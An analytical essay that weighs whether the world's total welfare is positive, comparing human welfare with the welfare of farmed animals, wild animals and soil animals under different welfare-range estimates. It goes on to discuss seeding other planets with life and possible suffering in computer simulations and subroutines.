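The average position is where a typical member of a species sits within its own range, from −1 for the worst possible state to 1 for the best. For animals, Fish relied mainly on an index from Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities. He assumed that humans rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the sixty years, but held each animal species' position constant because he found hardly any data on trends. Factory farming spread during those decades, so he thinks the later years were probably worse than he estimated.

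These are his main inputs for 2021, with the welfare of one individual worked out from them.

| Species | Welfare range | Average position | Welfare per individual | Number that cancels out one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 | |
| Pig | 0.515 | −0.4 | −0.206 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | −0.5 | −0.166 | 3.6 |
| Cow | 0.332 | −0.2 | −0.066 | 9 |
| Carp | 0.089 | −0.44 | −0.039 | 15 |
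| Shrimp | 0.031 | −0.4 | −0.012 | 48 |

About 7.9 billion people were alive in 2021, and at 0.6 units each they contribute about +4.7 billion. Chickens outnumbered people by slightly more than four to one, at 31.6 billion. With a welfare range of 0.332 and an average position of −0.5, they contribute about −5.2 billion, which more than offsets all human welfare. Fish also found that the welfare capacity of all farmed animals, which is population times welfare range, was more than twice that of humans. If that capacity was about 16 billion units and the average position was about −0.45, farmed animals contribute roughly −7 billion, and the overall total is around −2.4 billion.

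In 1961, about 3.1 billion people at 0.4 each contributed +1.2 billion. Chickens outnumbered people by less than a billion, so they contributed −0.7 billion at most. Over the next sixty years, the positive contribution from humans nearly quadrupled, while the negative contribution from chickens grew about eightfold. In Fish's full calculation, the total stayed positive and fairly steady for about twenty years, then dropped below zero and kept falling at an increasing rate.

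Chickens outweigh humans on their own, but only narrowly. They would not if their welfare range were below about 0.30 instead of 0.332, or if their average position were −0.45 instead of −0.5.

Fish counts happiness and suffering equally, so the negative total comes from the number of animals and the claim that a chicken's pains can be about a third as intense as a human's, not from a suffering-focused morality. Giving suffering more weight would make the total more negative. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness (N = 2), chickens outweigh humans at any welfare range above 0.15, and at N = 10, at any range above 0.03. These thresholds are a little too high, because the human figure of 0.6 subtracts the bad parts of human lives from the good parts at one to one.

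He also makes the factual assumption that each species' worst state is as far below neutral as its best state is above it. Rethink Priorities notes that a welfare range doesn't show where the neutral point is. Suppose the chicken range is 10 points. Fish's assumption would place it from −5 to 5, so a chicken halfway between neutral and its worst state would be at −2.5. If the range is really −9 to 1, a chicken at that halfway point is at −4.5, and his method misses nearly half of its suffering. If the range is −1 to 9, the chicken is at −0.5, and his method exaggerates its suffering fivefold.

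### Where the welfare ranges come from

Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, so Rethink Priorities started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings might signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare very different options, or help it learn. Under each theory, animals with more complex thinking, decisions or emotions might have more intense feelings.

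The team therefore searched the scientific literature for about a hundred traits in eleven farmed species, such as whether an animal can stop a habit that no longer earns a reward. They fed the results into several models and combined the outputs. They also allowed for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than humans do. They then multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient, meaning able to feel anything at all.

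The project assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumed that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. Under those assumptions, many differences between humans and chickens, such as the ability to do algebra, matter only if they make feelings more intense.

The results are very uncertain. The median estimate for chickens is 0.332, but the 5th percentile is 0.002 and the 95th is 0.869. With Fish's other inputs, chickens contribute −0.03 billion at the 5th percentile and −13.7 billion at the 95th, compared with +4.7 billion for humans. The estimates for shrimp range from 0 to 1.149. Rethink Priorities calls all its figures placeholders but thinks they are the best available.

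The critique *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* argues that multiplying the share of the behavioural traits a species shows by the probability that it is sentient reproduces the medians fairly well. A species with 40% of the traits and an 80% chance of sentience would get 0.32. The project scored each trait as present or absent, so it can't capture how different chickens' care for their young is from humans'. Rethink Priorities admits this and says it knows no way to grade the traits that wouldn't introduce a bias towards humans.

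Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, argues that a list of 5,000 traits would probably widen the gap between species, because animals with more sophisticated minds have a larger number of narrow abilities that the list could include. He also points out that a species can score low either because it lacks the traits or because nobody has looked for them.

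Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, agreed with these criticisms in his reply to Brobin. He said the errors run in both directions, since better data would probably raise the figures for fish and flies while graded traits would lower others. He described the models as toy models that nobody should trust on their own. His main argument was that if only feelings count, there is little reason to expect huge differences between species, and anyone who proposes one should have to justify it.

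Fischer's results depend mostly on this starting point. Fischer assumes the differences are small unless evidence shows otherwise, whereas most people start by assuming they are large. The evidence is too weak to change either view much.

### Kaufman's objection and other doubts about the inputs

Jeff Kaufman, another writer in the movement, thinks the people who produce these ranges are likely to favour animals, because few people spend years studying the moral weight of chickens unless they already care about chickens, and their colleagues usually care too. He expects a research group without that background would produce much lower figures. When he reran Fish's calculation, total welfare stayed roughly flat over the period with the animal weights divided by three, and rose with them divided by ten.

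Some of the people involved don't fit his description. Fischer has written a book criticising arguments for veganism. A co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, who did none of the research himself, said he used to value a year of human life about 300 times as much as a year of chicken life, assuming chickens are sentient. After reading the reports, he lowered this to about three times. Kaufman replied that even a starting value of 300 was probably unusually favourable to animals.

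Defenders of the ranges also say that people who have never thought about the question have biases too, since most of them eat animals. Surveys of the public don't resolve the disagreement. In one pair of informal online surveys, the median answer was that roughly 500 or 1,000 chickens have the moral value of one human. But most respondents in a representative survey of Belgian adults said that a bird's welfare range equals a human's and that a chicken raised for meat has a life below neutral. The surveys used different questions, and people can consistently believe that a chicken feels as intensely as they do and still care more about humans.

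I think Kaufman's suspicion is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it doesn't show what the right number is. His arithmetic is a stronger objection. Rethink Priorities itself estimates that giving up hedonism might cut its animal figures by about two-thirds. One alternative is an objective list theory, which counts things like friendship and knowledge as good in themselves. Cutting the chicken range by two-thirds gives 0.11, and chickens then contribute about −1.7 billion, which is far smaller in size than the positive contribution from humans. Many philosophers prefer objective list theories to hedonism, so the objection doesn't depend on an unusual view.

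Rethink Priorities considers a factor of three fairly minor because it built the ranges to compare charities. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, once estimated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a year of chicken life counts the same as a year of human life. Dividing that estimate by three would still leave the chicken campaigns doing more than 3,000 times as much good per dollar. But when a negative total is only slightly larger than the positive one, dividing it by three makes the overall balance positive.

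William MacAskill got a very different result in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* by using the number of neurons as a rough measure of how much an animal can feel. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million, so a chicken's welfare range would be about 0.003 of a human's. By that measure, humans outweigh all farmed animals thirty to one, and their combined welfare is negative only if farmed animals' suffering is at least forty times as intense as average human happiness. But neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, and many of them, such as those used for arithmetic, may have nothing to do with feeling.

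Other critics went further than Kaufman, saying that the ranges and positions are essentially invented. Fish used single figures throughout, and the critics thought honest ranges would have been so wide that nobody could tell whether total welfare is positive or negative. They are right that the sign is unknown, and Fish's wording allows for this. He says he tried to choose inputs more likely to understate animal suffering than overstate it, and his total stayed negative when he left out shrimp. But anyone who reports from human data alone that the world is getting better is implicitly counting chickens' welfare as zero.

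The figures for humans are also uncertain. Fish based the rise from 0.4 to 0.6 on measures such as health and income, but happiness researchers disagree about whether average happiness has risen in recent decades. If the average was still 0.4 in 2021, humans contribute only +3.2 billion, which lowers the total.

The estimate of human welfare could also be too low. Rethink Priorities defined the best human state as the average welfare of a person in full health, which is far below the greatest pleasure a human can feel, so most people should be close to 1. At 0.9, humans would contribute +7.1 billion, enough to outweigh the chickens and about equal in size to the rough figure for all farmed animals.

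### Newer ranges and larger counts

Oxford University Press published the project's findings as a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, in 2024. Fischer announced it in *New Open Access Book*, where he stood by one general claim, that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than the worst human ones. The book gives averages of 0.40 for chickens, 0.44 for pigs, 0.24 for carp and 0.27 for shrimp. The chicken and pig figures are close to the old ones, but the carp figure is nearly three times as high and the shrimp figure nearly nine times.

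Newer counts of farmed animals also change the results. One set, for a world of 8.1 billion people, includes about 27 billion chickens, 223 billion farmed fish and 230 billion farmed shrimp, which is fewer chickens but far more fish and shrimp than Fish used. The table applies his positions to these counts, using the carp figures for all farmed fish. Amounts are in billions of units.

| Group | Number alive | Total with the 2023 ranges | Total with the 2024 ranges |
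|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.1 billion | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Chickens | 27.2 billion | −4.5 | −5.4 |
| Farmed fish | 223 billion | −8.7 | −23.5 |
| Farmed shrimp | 230 billion | −2.9 | −24.8 |
| All four | | about −11 | about −49 |

With the 2023 ranges, chickens alone no longer outweigh humans, but fish and shrimp make the total far more negative than before. With the 2024 ranges, fish and shrimp account for about nine-tenths of the animal total. Whether the total is positive or negative now depends less on how chickens feel and more on how fish and shrimp feel, which is harder to find out. If fish and shrimp feel nothing, the total with the 2023 ranges is slightly positive.

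In a comment on Brobin's critique, Vasco Grilo showed that the book's ranges can be reproduced quite well by raising a species' neuron count, as a share of the human count, to the power 0.188. A power of 1 would make the range proportional to neuron count, and a power of 0 would make it equal for every species. Chickens have about 0.26% as many neurons as humans, so their range is about 0.33 at a power of 0.188, 0.05 at a power of 0.5, and 0.003 at a power of 1.

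Grilo used the rule to calculate totals for cattle, chickens, fish, shrimp and farmed insects. At a power of 0.19, their net suffering is about 53 times as large as all human welfare. At 0.5 it is 2.5 times as large, and above about 0.61 human welfare is larger. When he replaced neurons with the energy an animal uses at rest and left out shrimp and insects, the animal total went from −4.6 times human welfare at a power of 0.5 to slightly positive at 1.5. It turns positive because he assumes that cattle have good lives, and cattle count for more as the power rises.

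His figures are not directly comparable with Fish's because he lets a life fall far below −1. He puts farmed fish at −5.4 and shrimp at −8.8 on a scale where a fully healthy life is 1. These values are so low partly because he judges less than a second of excruciating pain to be as bad as a whole day of milder but still hurtful pain.

### What today's balance says about the future

Fish did this work partly to learn what kind of world digital minds might arrive in, and he thought the record was a bad sign. He worries most about lock-in, meaning that the present trend could become permanent. Forecasting from today's balance, though, requires knowing which parts of it are likely to last.

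Animal farming may not keep growing. Population growth is slowing, and there is a limit to how much meat each person can eat. Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, could become cheaper than chicken, though some people doubt that it will ever replace all farmed meat. Chickens are an inefficient way to turn plants into food, which would matter a lot to space settlers who had to build every square metre of their farmland. And if most future minds run on computers, even a very large number of chickens would have little effect on the total amount of suffering and happiness.

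Animal farming follows a more general pattern that could recur, in which powerful beings use powerless ones to produce something, harm them because it is cheaper, and don't care enough to pay for anything better. It would recur only if future production relied on beings that can suffer, rather than on machines without feelings.

Good treatment also has to cost more than bad treatment. One commenter on Fish's estimate said that people harm farmed animals out of indifference, not malice, and that indifference could just as easily turn out well for those affected. Others said that cattle and sheep on open pasture in New Zealand, and hens and goats that roam by day in Uganda, probably have decent lives even though their owners keep them for profit. I think indifference alone could lead to good or bad treatment, but competition can push it towards bad treatment, because space and slower growth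 cost money and a farmer who provides them has to charge more than one who doesn't. If future workers did better work when content, competition would favour treating them well.

Finally, the argument depends on this indifference lasting. Dusel and Wieck reported in a 2025 review that official cost-benefit analyses mostly ignore effects on animals or count them only when humans care about them. Greater wealth hasn't solved this so far, since factory farming spread between 1961 and 2021 even as incomes rose enormously. The Belgian survey suggests that ignorance isn't the main problem, if most people already think chickens feel a great deal and live badly.

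On the other hand, even weak concern for animals can be enough if treating them well is cheap. People who wouldn't pay twice as much for higher-welfare chicken might switch to a chicken-free product that tastes and costs the same.

A single case like factory farming can shift a forecast only so far. Suppose you start out undecided between two views. On the first, powerful beings neglect powerless ones by default, and the chance of seeing something like factory farming by now was 90%. On the second, neglect depends on the circumstances, and the chance was 50%. Seeing factory farming should then raise your confidence in the first view from 50% to about 64%. Slavery also harmed the powerless for the sake of cheap production, but it is mixed evidence because most countries eventually abolished it. Abolition may be a poor guide to the future of farmed animals, though, because enslaved people could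 argue, escape and rebel, and chickens can do little of that.

The way people treat chickens is an equally good guide to how they might treat other powerless beings whether the world's total welfare today is positive or negative. The total may well be positive if a chicken's welfare range is only a tenth of a human's.

The total matters more for a default ratio of happiness to suffering. Total human welfare divided by total farmed-animal suffering is about 0.7 with Fish's 2021 inputs. In Kaufman's versions, it is about 2 with the animal weights divided by three and nearly 7 with them divided by ten. All three ratios leave out wild animals, and Fish said including them could change his conclusions. They have made up almost all animal life for hundreds of millions of years, so a default ratio based on the record so far has to include them.

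## Wild animals on Earth and on other planets

Many of the writers who fear a bad future also believe that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment, mainly because of how animals reproduce. If they are right, taking wildlife to other planets would add more suffering than happiness.

### Most young animals die early

In a population of constant size, each mother leaves on average one daughter who survives to breed. Most species produce far more young than that. According to typical figures reprinted in the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), a box turtle lays 2 to 7 eggs at a time, a golden trout about 1,400 to 2,300, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 and an eastern oyster at least half a million. If a bullfrog lays 10,000 eggs once in her life and two of the young replace their parents, the other 9,998 die before breeding. Some die as eggs and presumably feel nothing.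 The rest starve, fall ill or are eaten, most when very young.

Ng thought that an animal that dies before mating probably has a bad life, because its death hurts and it has had little time to enjoy anything. In many species a few strong males do most of the mating, so some of the survivors also miss out on mating, which he considered a major source of pleasure. The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta made a similar argument from population dynamics in 2010, and this argument is still the usual reason people give for thinking that suffering predominates in nature.

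Ng also gave an example in which each adult has ten offspring. Three survive to breed, with lives worth +2, and seven die early, with lives worth −1. The ten lives add up to −1, and the total gets worse as the population grows. If each adult instead has five offspring and two survive, the total is +1. In the standard model of competing species, equilibrium population sizes don't depend on birth rates, so nature could in principle support just as many adults with far fewer early deaths. Ng thought any attempt to bring this about would have to wait for much better science.

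The most important numbers in the example are assumed, since nobody has measured how bad an early death is compared with how good a full life is. Counting lives can also mislead. A pair of trout might have 2,000 young, of which two live for four years and 1,998 die after a week, each with a final hour of agony. The final hours add up to 83 days, while the survivors live for 2,920 days in total, so the agony would have to be about 35 times as intense as the survivors' average happiness to outweigh it, which is plausible. But the short-lived young also live for nearly 14,000 days in total, almost five times as long as the survivors. The balance therefore depends heavily on whether an ordinary hour in a hatchling's life feels slightly good, slightly bad or like nothing, which can't be determined from egg counts.

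### Ng's proof and the step that failed

Ng tried to support the intuition with a proof. He assumed that pleasure is an animal's reward for success, that suffering is its punishment for failure, and that a bigger gap between the two motivates it more. In his model, both feelings use up energy and tissue, and each extra unit of these resources adds less feeling than the one before. He assumed that this relationship, which mathematicians call concave, is the same for enjoyment and suffering.

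Let n be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds. A successful animal gets enjoyment E at a cost of C_E, and a failing one gets suffering S at a cost of C_S. In Ng's model, natural selection favours the split of resources that gives the largest

E + S, subject to C_E + n × C_S = a fixed budget.

The budget includes n because failure happens n times as often as success. At the best split, the last unit of resources spent on suffering must produce n times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment. This gives S′ = n × E′, where S′ and E′ are the amounts of suffering and enjoyment that one more unit produces. Because returns diminish, each failure receives fewer resources than each success, and so hurts less than each success pleases.

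But there are n failures for each success, and Ng claimed that their combined suffering, n × S, must exceed E whenever n is greater than one and the curves flatten out. He named this result the Buddhist Premise. He did not derive this inequality in his appendix. For the case of two failures per success, he wrote only that it was "easy to see".

Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that the claim is false. At the best split, n equals S′ divided by E′, so n × S is greater than E exactly when S × S′ is greater than E × E′. Each product is half the slope of the squared curve. Suffering is therefore sure to exceed enjoyment if the square of the curve flattens out, a stricter condition than the one Ng had assumed.

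Three simple curves show how much this matters. All three use a ratio of eight failures to every success, and amounts are in multiples of one failing animal's suffering.

| Feeling produced by C units of resources | Suffering of the eight that fail | Enjoyment of the one that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/4) | 8 | 2 |
| C^(1/2) | 8 | 8 |
| C^(3/4) | 8 | 512 |

All three curves flatten out and so meet Ng's original condition, but suffering exceeds happiness in the first case, equals it in the second and falls far short of it in the third.

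Groff and Ng then worked through a logarithmic curve, on which feeling equals ln(αC + 1). They chose it partly because people's happiness tends to rise with the logarithm of their income, though Groff admits that applying this to evolution is a huge leap. Whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on α multiplied by M, the budget for feeling per animal. At every failure rate above one to one, their formula gives more suffering if that product exceeds about 1.72 and more enjoyment if it is below 1. Between those values, the result depends on the failure rate. Nobody knows the value of the product for any animal. A larger budget shifts the balance towards suffering, so they suggested that species with more intense experiences may fare worse.

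The model also assumes that enjoyment and suffering take equal resources to produce. People generally mind a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, but Groff and Ng argue that this doesn't show that suffering takes fewer resources. In the wild, they say, a loss is more likely to mean starvation than an equal gain is to mean survival, so animals would evolve to fear losses more even if both feelings took the same resources.

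The proof had probably influenced more people than had read it. Groff (2019) says in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* that writers on the subject often cite several sources for the claim that suffering dominates nature, all of which cite Ng. In a reply to Groff, Tomasik says that friends he showed the proof to in 2006 found it too speculative, and that he agreed. The correction does not affect the simpler argument about early deaths. Groff says that suffering may well dominate, but that the model can't be used to determine whether it does.

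### How much a short life hurts

The corrected model did suggest a new reason for optimism. If failure is very common, severe suffering at each failure would use a lot of resources, so natural selection should make it milder. In Groff's example, a species that loses 99 of every 100 young is compared with one that loses 50. In the model, each young animal lost suffers less in the first species than in the second.

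The best criticism of this idea is Lukas Gloor's *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026). Gloor accepts that the idea may hold for adult mayflies, which live only a day or two and so lose little if they injure a leg. He thinks it fails for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but those that survive need their limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so they benefit from pain that teaches them to avoid injury. Every turtle that breeds was once a hatchling, and natural selection cannot delay the capacity for pain until the most dangerous stage of life is over.

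Hunger and fear are another problem for the idea, because they direct attention now instead of teaching a lesson for later. An animal that got used to constant hunger would stop looking for food. Prey animals also stay anxious when no predator is near, because anxiety keeps them alert. Gloor adds that some suffering serves no purpose, such as that caused by an internal parasite the host can't remove, or by arthritis in an animal too old for natural selection to have much effect on it. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, whereas one in permanent bliss would probably neglect the things that keep it alive. This is his strongest point, because it gives a reason to expect long stretches of extreme feeling to be bad more often than good.

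He is less convincing when he says that background feelings should lean negative because there are more ways for things to be wrong than right. The number of ways to be uncomfortable doesn't determine how much time an animal spends uncomfortable. A well-fed animal might spend most of a mild day in the one comfortable state. Ng himself thought that people feel neutral most of the time when they aren't starving, eating or having sex.

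The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit also defended a happier picture of nature in a 2023 paper on positive wild-animal welfare. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper that opposes creating new ecosystems, lists them among the few sources of support for the view that nature contains more pleasure than suffering. The draft also cites their conclusion to support the point that anyone relying on such a surplus would need far stronger evidence. That seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who relies on there being more suffering than pleasure.

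Doubts about very short lives weaken the pessimists' case the most. A fish larva may die within seconds and may have very little experience of any kind before that. When someone at Groff's talk on the paper asked for evidence that premature death means suffering, Groff said the evidence on all such questions was very uncertain, and that people usually make the claim as a quick intuitive judgment. The discussant, Mal Graham of Wild Animal Initiative, a group that studies the welfare of wild animals, pointed out that the intuition works best for animals related to us. Most ants never reproduce, because their queens do it for the colony, so an ant's failure to breed is little evidence of how its life goes.

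Gloor, Groff and Tomasik all trust close study of individual animals more than models. Tomasik would start by watching videos of animals and reading about their lives, though he accepts that this makes it easy to project human feelings onto them. He thinks such study wouldn't end the dispute, because most of it is about values. He believes that pleasure can't outweigh the worst pains, so he would consider nature bad whatever biologists found.

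### Insects, mites and nematodes

Frogs, fish and turtles feature in most discussions of wild animals but make up a tiny fraction of their number. Tomasik estimates that there are around a billion billion (10^18) insects. Newer estimates for the smallest animals are higher. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's soils hold about 10^19 arthropods, the group that includes insects, and that around 95% of these are mites and springtails. Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated that the top layer of soil holds about 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, which are tiny worms, or some 54 billion for each person.

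The table applies both neuron-based measures from the previous section to these animals. The first makes capacity proportional to neuron count, and the second to neuron count raised to Grilo's power of 0.188. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons. The 10,000 neurons given for a typical mite or springtail are a guess for the sake of the arithmetic. The last two columns count one person as 1.

| Group | Number alive | Neurons each | Total capacity, proportional to neurons | Total capacity, Grilo's rule |
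|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.1 billion | 86 billion | 8.1 billion | 8.1 billion |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 10,000 | 1.2 trillion | 5 × 10^17 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^19 |

Weighting animals in proportion to their neuron counts made humans outweigh all farmed animals, but it gives soil nematodes about 190 times the capacity of humanity and soil arthropods more than 140 times. Grilo fitted his rule to farmed species, so applying it to a worm with 302 neurons is a large extrapolation, but the simpler proportional method is enough to show that soil animals outweigh humans. To bring nematodes level with humans, you would have to raise the ratio of neurons per nematode to neurons per human to a power of about 1.27.

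If welfare is weighted in proportion to neuron count, whether the world's total is positive or negative depends on how the average nematode feels. On Fish's scale, humans contributed about +4.9 billion. Nematodes contribute −15 billion if their average welfare is −0.01, which is almost neutral, and +15 billion if it is +0.01. No study of animal behaviour could tell those two averages apart, and the difference between them is far larger than all the effects people have had on the welfare of each other and their livestock.

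Many people would deny that nematodes feel anything, but they would need to be very confident to leave nematodes out of the total. If nematodes are sentient and average −0.4, the figure Fish gave to shrimp, they contribute about −620 billion. Even a 1% chance that they are sentient then adds −6.2 billion to the expected total, which cancels all human welfare. That figure averages a 99% chance of no welfare at all with a 1% chance of immense suffering, and it is questionable whether anyone should act on it. Dropping nematodes doesn't help much, since mites and springtails raise the same problem. A total that depends on animals whose feelings scientists can study with some confidence has to exclude insects too.

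The record so far doesn't give forecasts a default ratio of happiness to suffering. The ratio could be almost anything if soil animals are included, and leaving them out means making the most important choice before looking at any evidence. The record of wild animals matters most if the future contains a lot of wildlife.

### Spreading wildlife on purpose

Wild animals could come to live on other planets in two main ways. Settlers could terraform a planet, which means remaking its surface and air so that people can live there, and stock it with plants and animals. Or people could send microbes to lifeless planets, where animals might eventually evolve from them. Scientists call this directed panspermia, and uncrewed probes could do it, which avoids the difficulty of keeping settlers alive. Michael Mautner and Claudius Gros have both made proposals of this kind. Tomasik complains that people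 who discuss such plans almost always ignore the feelings of the animals that would result.

The moral concern with seeding a planet with microbes is whatever evolves there later, and probably not the microbes. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that only a conscious being can be better or worse off, which would exclude microbes unless they turn out to be conscious.

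Gary O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, compares people who would seed a planet with life to creators who have duties to what they create. These people could predict the suffering, but they would die long before the animals appeared and could not care for them. O'Brien also doubts that an expected surplus of pleasure justifies creating new beings, and he thinks evolution tends to produce scarcity and conflict wherever it happens. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that natural selection on another planet would probably produce pain again, because animals that learn to avoid injury leave more descendants and there is some evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward.

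Objecting to new wildlife doesn't mean someone should want to destroy the wildlife on Earth, though people sometimes argue that it does. A good analogy in the draft is that you can think it wrong to conceive a child you intend to abandon without wanting to kill orphans. Animals that already exist mostly try to stay alive, and a world without them might change people for the worse, but neither is a reason to create more of them.

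The case for seeding other planets usually appeals to the value of life itself. Sivula (2022), in *The cosmic significance of directed panspermia*, says this case depends on which theory of environmental value is correct and on how common life is in our part of the galaxy. If living things have value apart from how they feel, and nearby planets are dead, seeding them could seem very good. He also imagines someone who thinks a galaxy with life is better than one without, even if it contains more suffering than happiness, but grants that this won't persuade anyone already worried about suffering. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, note that ethical theories that value all living things support seeding, both to make life more abundant and to protect it from extinction on Earth, but that seeding risks creating suffering on an astronomical scale if sentient animals evolve.

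People who don't think nature is bad may still hesitate to seed a planet with life, because the planet might stay alive for billions of years, while a decision to wait can be reversed. Gloor adds that even someone who believes nature contains more happiness than suffering can find better uses for a planet than copying Earth's ecosystems. An ecosystem that nobody designed for happiness is unlikely to be the best way to produce it.

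Microbes also take a long time to evolve into animals, roughly three billion years on Earth. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy in the meantime would reach the seeded planets well before anything on them could suffer, and could then reconsider what to do with them. Microbial seeding is therefore most dangerous if the people who do it die out soon afterwards, or if their descendants feel bound to leave living planets alone. Sending complex organisms instead would shorten this delay.

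### Rescue missions

Space travel could also help wild animals. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use technology to abolish suffering, coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would find suffering animals on other planets and relieve them. If such animals exist, people can't help them by staying on Earth. The philosopher Milan Ćirković has made the related point that if people never leave Earth and eventually die out, wild animals here and elsewhere will go on suffering with no people to help them.

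Tomasik likes the idea of rescuing animals on other planets but doesn't expect it to make up for the harm from spreading life. Nobody has found life on another planet, and he thinks that most of what exists is probably bacteria and plants. Rescue missions would also struggle to win support, because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone and other people wouldn't want to pay for the energy unless they planned to mine the planet anyway. Spreading life is easier because far more planets may be able to support life than already have it, and launching small capsules of microbes takes less effort than sending probes that could repair an ecosystem.

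The lack of known alien life counts against rescue missions, although it reflects how little anyone has looked as much as how rare such life is. Rescue is also harder, since a seeding capsule only has to arrive, while a rescuer has to understand what it finds. Tomasik's remark that we already know Earth's life is sentient is a weaker reason. It applies to rabbits and fish that settlers bring with them, but animals that evolved from seeded bacteria over billions of years would be nearly as alien as native ones, so anyone who doubts that native animals would be conscious should have similar doubts about these. Tomasik does think consciousness is fairly likely to appear among intelligent civilisations, because it seems useful for planning. If so, both rescue and seeding would matter more.

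Public support is also uncertain, and Tomasik himself says that people might not want to spread life much, though some do. A civilisation that cared enough about wild animals to travel between stars to help them would be unlikely to create more of them carelessly. A civilisation that ignored them would not send rescuers, and would spread wildlife only if it had some other use for it. His comparison is persuasive mainly for a civilisation like ours, in which many people love wild places and few think about how the animals in them feel. It is reasonable to guess that civilisation will stay like this in the near future, but that guess is much less reliable for the next million years.

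Tomasik also concedes a point that makes the whole subject less important. Estimates suggest that terraforming a planet would take thousands of years or more, and he expects digital minds as capable as humans within a few hundred years at most. Such minds wouldn't need air or soil, so the reason to terraform might be gone before anyone finished. Biological settlers might also find it quicker to build large rotating habitats, where they could choose which animals to bring. He still regards seeding as a long-run problem, because it requires no settlers and people could do it without a practical reason. But he thinks close to 100% of planets could be turned into computers, far more than could ever support a forest, and those computers could run simulated wildlife too.

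## Suffering in simulations and computer processes

Tomasik distinguishes sentient simulations, which model creatures on purpose, from suffering subroutines, which are working parts of a larger program that nobody built to resemble a creature. Both could exist wherever there is power for computers, even without a habitable planet. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he says he learned from Carl Shulman in 2009 that subroutines might matter morally, and coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" two years later.

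### What a civilisation might run

Scientists who wanted to know what kinds of aliens exist could simulate evolution on many kinds of planet. Most of the simulated animals would die soon after birth, as real ones do. The scientists could also simulate organisms that never evolved, to find out what kinds of mind are possible.

War planning could also create simulated minds. Game-playing programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations and comparing how they end. Tomasik imagines rival AI systems planning wars in a similar way. A system that played out 10,000 versions of a battle between a million soldiers would create ten billion simulated soldiers, even if it then decided not to fight. He thinks an accurate plan would need detailed soldiers, though he grants in the dialogue that large-scale approximations can sometimes ignore small-scale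 detail. The need for detailed soldiers seems doubtful, because a planner would use the simplest model that gives the right answer, just as weather forecasters predict the weather without simulating molecules.

Tomasik's main example of a suffering subroutine comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by using rewards to make it more likely to repeat an action and penalties to make it less likely. He thinks programs that learn this way might resemble our brains' pain systems closely enough to suffer. In a separate paper, he suggests that some existing programs of this kind may be "marginally sentient".

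An advanced AI working on string theory might set up several research teams that compete for computing power, and spread news of each discovery within the team to encourage more work of the same kind. A discovery could bring pleasure or temporary relief from constant discomfort. Tomasik calls the first design "gradients of bliss", a phrase he takes from David Pearce, and the second "gradients of agony". If both designs get the work done, a designer who cares about suffering can choose the first.

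It isn't clear how to count such minds. An AI might organise its work like a company, with ten divisions, a hundred teams and a thousand workers. The AI could contain one mind, a thousand or 1,111, depending on which levels are conscious. Tomasik leaves the problem to later generations. In Reducing Suffering's *what are suffering subroutines*, he treats humans as a kind of subroutine and sees no sharp boundary between us and simpler ones.

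### The energy argument

Tomasik expects that a civilisation collecting far more of the Sun's output than reaches Earth would run far more minds, and so contain more suffering. The shares and the power per computer mind in this example are invented.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 watts |
| One thousandth of it, collected in space | 3.8 × 10^23 watts |
| 1% of that, spent on running minds | 3.8 × 10^21 watts |
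| Power for one human-like mind, at 1,000 times what a brain uses | 20,000 watts |
| Number of minds | 1.9 × 10^17 |
| Minds for each person alive today | about 23 million |

The minds would suffer more in total than humanity does today if the average mind suffered more than a 23-millionth as much as the average person. If only one mind in a thousand suffered, and did so as much as the average person, the total would be about 23,000 times humanity's. This could still be a wonderful future, because the other 999 might be very happy.

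Wild animals make the comparison less clear. If capacity for welfare is proportional to neuron count, the animals in Earth's soil have the capacity of about 2.7 trillion people, and the computers in the table have 70,000 times that capacity. But under Grilo's rule, which gives small animals much more weight, the soil animals have about sixty times the capacity of the computers. The civilisation would have to collect 6% of the Sun's output to match the soil animals.

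The same rule also makes small computer minds important. If the power a mind needs is proportional to its number of neurons, a simulated nematode would need 3.5 billionths of the power of a simulated human but have 2.6% of the capacity. Computers running worm-sized processes would then have about seven million times as much capacity per watt as computers running human-like ones. So anyone who gives insects and worms a lot of weight also has the most reason to worry about simple subroutines.

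### Four assumptions

Tomasik's argument that subroutines would add greatly to suffering rests on four assumptions:

1. Computers can be conscious.
2. Some useful processes suffer.
3. No cheaper signal replaces the suffering.
4. The owners of the computers don't care enough to prevent it.

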